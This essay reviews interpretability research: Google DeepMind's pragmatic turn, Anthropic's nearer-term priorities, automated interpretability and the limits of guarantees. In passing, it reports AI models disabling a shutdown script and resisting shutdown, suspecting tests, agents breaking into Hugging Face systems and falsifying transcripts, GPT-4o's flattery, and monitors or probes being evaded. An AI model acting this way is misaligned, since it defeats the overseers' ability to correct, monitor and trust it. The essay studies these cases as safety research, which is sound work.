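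Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers the claim that explanations of complex systems must grow until they are useless. He writes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and "the biologists seem undaunted by their project". Determinism makes experiments repeatable but doesn't make the account shorter, since a printed page of random digits is deterministic too and has no short description. The comparison with biology is a better argument, because biologists can explain how penicillin kills a bacterium without a complete account of the bacterium: the drug stops it from building its cell wall.

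### Explaining one behaviour, or one principle

Something similar has worked for language models. Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer. Two researchers supervised by the Google DeepMind team compared such a model with the older model it was trained from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model drops one approach and tries another. The older model could also do this fairly well if it was given the "Wait". So the researchers let the older model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to change approach. This recovered a substantial part of the improvement, which suggests that the extra training had largely taught the model when to reconsider.

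Another project found features that distinguish people and things the model can recall facts about from those it can't. By changing these features, researchers could make the model invent answers to questions it would otherwise decline to answer, or decline to answer easy ones.

Both results cover many prompts at once and predicted what an intervention would do, without explaining how the model stores even one fact. The incompressibility argument doesn't apply to explanations like these, because it concerns only accounts that leave nothing out.

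### Why keep trying for all of it?

A few days after Google DeepMind's statement, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defended the goal of fully understanding how networks work. It argues that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that pass strict tests, including in sparse models, and that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. The circuit for closing quotation marks supports this. But sparse models still cost far more to train than ordinary ones, and Google DeepMind sees no sign that the cost will fall enough for the leading models to be trained this way.

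Potts defends the analysis of neural networks against people who regard AI as engineering and think such analysis is overrated. He compares them to epidemiologists who say they don't need genetics. He also lists improvements that came from looking inside networks. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of inspecting an image classifier to build a better one, and more recent findings about attention have improved several kinds of model.

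Some sceptics cite Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Potts replies that more computing power alone would not have made today's very long prompts possible. Early transformers encoded the position of each word in a way that didn't scale well, and researchers helped make long prompts possible by studying what was wrong with it and finding better ways. This is a good reply, but Potts counts almost any careful study of a network as interpretability, and none of these improvements required a complete account of the model.

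Potts is least confident about safety. When an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, excessively flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis and fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit. In August 2025 Potts wrote that he still had no success story. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, while investing in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

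A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a different case for ambitious research, arguing that nobody can foresee how basic science will be used. In the commenter's example, Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world and would have fared badly with a ten-year plan. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. The example is also selective, because we don't remember the people whose open-ended projects came to nothing. Still, it shows that a lack of immediate uses is a poor reason for everyone to stop such research, and Google DeepMind's team agrees that some of the field should continue.

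Goodfire, which makes the boldest current claims in its work on neurons, says in *On optimism for interpretability* that people can build understandable frontier models. It is unsure only whether they will do so before superintelligent models are in wide use. Goodfire sells this kind of work, so its optimism is unsurprising, but people can test its claim.

### Can AI agents do the labour?

Much of the pessimism about complete accounts dates from when people had to do the work by hand. At an hour per neuron, one AI agent would need about 180 years to describe the 1.6 million MLP neurons of Qwen3-32B, but 10,000 agents would need less than a week. AI agents have already described neurons in another Qwen model.

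Explaining how the neurons combine is harder. Those 1.6 million neurons form about 1.3 trillion pairs, and at an hour per pair, the same 10,000 agents would need more than 14,000 years. Most pairs presumably don't matter, but the agents would need a way to identify the ones that do, which adding more agents wouldn't provide.

The agents may also be less capable than the model they study. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (November 2026), tsogt thinks this needn't stop them. The essay relies on the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different models come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve. If so, a weaker model could recognise much of what it finds in a stronger one. It would have the most trouble with concepts that only the stronger model has, which are of particular interest to people worried about superhuman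 AI.

*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, gives the example of a family doctor using an AI system to help with a diagnosis. It considers letting users question and edit models in ordinary language, because neurons and autoencoder features are often hard to interpret. But it warns that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what the model did. The doctor would therefore need an answer that someone had checked against the model's internals.

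### If only machines could hold the account

Suppose the agents produced a correct account of the model that was too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. People might still understand the model collectively, as they do a modern CPU. Large teams design a CPU, and no one person holds all of it in mind. We say that people understand it because someone can explain each part, and because fixed interfaces let them put their explanations together. To find out why a division went wrong, an engineer can ask the people who designed the divider and ignore most of the chip.

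An account held by machines could work the same way, if people could ask about any behaviour and get an answer short enough to follow and specific enough to test. The account's total length wouldn't matter much, because people could use it without reading all of it, as they do with an encyclopedia.

A single answer could be correct but too long to understand. People can be sure of the results of some of the machine-written proofs described earlier without understanding the arguments. If an explanation of why a chatbot refused one request were like that, the chatbot's owners would have a correct account of the refusal and still not know why it happened. Using the account to predict other refusals would add nothing, because they can already predict them perfectly by running the chatbot. The account would be more useful if they could use it to find out something that they can't by running the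 model, such as whether any possible prompt would make it reveal a password.

People would also have to trust it. Someone has to test a statement like "this neuron detects flattery" by changing the neuron, because a proof checker can't verify it. And since the parts of a language model have no fixed interfaces, a short and accurate answer about one part could omit an interaction with another that changes the outcome. CPU designers face this problem occasionally, as with Spectre, but people interpreting language models could face it with every question.

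### Google DeepMind gives up on completeness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. By December 2025 it had switched to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which means working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, summarized Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

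The team was disappointed with its own progress and everyone else's. It had spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders copy activations more accurately, then realised it didn't know how useful a more accurate copy was. Other obstacles looked hard to overcome. Features overlap across layers as well as within them, and when an experiment deletes one part of a model, other parts can compensate, which spoils the experiment. Newer models are also harder to explain because an agent that writes 10,000 tokens has run its network 10,000 times, with a random choice after each run and results from other programs arriving in between. A circuit for a single token covers very little of that process.

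Meanwhile, models had begun to do things worth investigating for their own sake, such as recognising when they were being tested. The team now recommends choosing a "proxy task", an objective test of progress towards a larger goal, and trying the simplest method first. Exploratory work should normally show some promise within about two weeks.

Its example of a simple method is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish a set of maths problems, even after a request to allow the shutdown. This looked like a machine protecting itself. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they stated that shutdown came first, it always complied. They never looked at an activation. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally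 resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.)

Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did require looking inside the model. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that the model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in over 80% of them that it suspected a test. Researchers found directions in the activations that seemed to represent this suspicion, some of them by comparing only the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario" with the same sentence using "real" instead of "fictional". When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often. With some of the directions, it also took the harmful action in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios, though the rate was 5% or less in most settings. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

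*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) concludes that simple steering did better than more complex methods. It also stresses that nobody understood much of what was happening inside the model. This limited understanding was enough to show that a score of zero was misleading, but not to show how the model would behave outside a test. Nanda's team admits that the steering directions might themselves have contained something harmful. The tests with random directions don't rule this out, because a random direction is unlikely to contain anything harmful.

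In the statement, the team answers "Maybe?" to the question "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" The team concedes that it has given up on complete reverse-engineering, but denies that safety requires it. It still regards that work as one reasonable bet among several, to be judged by what it makes possible.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to this way of judging. It argues that interpretability takes extra work and still has to compete with methods that don't look inside the model. The projects that survive are therefore those that do best on the chosen measure, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The essay recommends that researchers commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measure.

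This is a real danger. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do very well on a benchmark but miss a strategic liar. But the choice is less stark than the essay makes it seem, because a proxy task can be a test of understanding. In one study the team cites, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others had to find it. The explanation of the exclusive-or network had to pass a similar test when it predicted −1.

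Commenters criticised the change for opposite reasons. One saw it as another sign that AI safety researchers no longer even aspired to solve the problem. Another, who had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years, thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the field's hero worship.

### Anthropic looks for nearer results

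Anthropic's team kept the larger goal for longer. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) treated superposition as the first problem to solve, before finding ways to scale up. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey explained why the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that reading what models write may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models write out less of their reasoning, monitors that read only text will miss more.

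Models have also started causing incidents that someone has to investigate. They have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Henry describes how little evidence investigators may have. In July 2026, agents running a security benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, worked from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and METR could not query the main model involved. Activations might have helped, though nobody has shown that current tools could have made sense of such a long episode.

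Lindsey reports that researchers have struggled to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms but have had more success translating activations into text. Anthropic already uses such translations in monitors for its deployed models, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

Critics had attacked the tools before Anthropic announced its new priorities. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* singles out natural language autoencoders as failing by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and the verbalizer can fabricate the thoughts that people want to monitor. Probes can be evaded. Henry reports that Bailey and colleagues got a model's activations past a probe every time, though they needed access to the probe or control over training. A monitor that sometimes fabricates can still help people decide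 where to look, as long as someone checks its output. If nobody checks, or if training has taught the model to evade the monitor, a reassuring report is very weak evidence.

### How much understanding is enough?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers gave varied and sometimes unrelated reasons for wanting interpretable models, and that many gave none. The reasons matter here because they require different amounts of understanding.

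| Purpose | What it takes | Does it need a complete account? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour in ordinary use | Tests on similar prompts | No |
| Predict behaviour in unusual situations | The mechanism of that behaviour, and the conditions in which it works | No |
| Repair a fault | A cause that people can change, and a check for side effects | No |
| Rule out a dangerous behaviour on every input | A proof about the whole model, or a barrier outside it | Nearly, unless a barrier will do |
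| Satisfy scientific curiosity | Whatever answers the question | Only if the question is about everything |

Tests work well for ordinary use because later inputs resemble the ones tested. When they don't, a network can fail, as the networks that sorted random lists did when given consecutive numbers. Anyone who knew that those networks needed gaps between the numbers could have predicted this failure without knowing what every MLP unit did.

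Ruling something out is much harder. If a model passes a million randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three in a million similar prompts. At a billion such prompts a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 daily failures. The estimate also doesn't cover people who deliberately choose prompts to make the model misbehave.

Partial understanding of a model isn't enough to show that it is safe. Finding one harmful mechanism is enough to show that a model is dangerous, but if people find none in the parts they have examined, the other parts could still contain one. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". In the interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he saw no realistic way to understand enough of a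 model to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

A guarantee doesn't require an explanation of every part. The compact proofs about networks that find the largest of four numbers put limits on what the unexplained parts could do, and similar limits would be enough for a language model if they were tight. So far they are tight only for very small networks.

Some guarantees can come from outside the network. A chess program can check every move its network proposes and reject the illegal ones, so it never plays an illegal move even if nobody knows how the network works. This is possible because the rules of chess define an illegal move exactly. A company can use the same approach to stop an AI agent from deleting files or sending money without permission, since ordinary software can recognise those actions. The approach doesn't work for bad medical advice, because no program can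 reliably recognise every instance of it.
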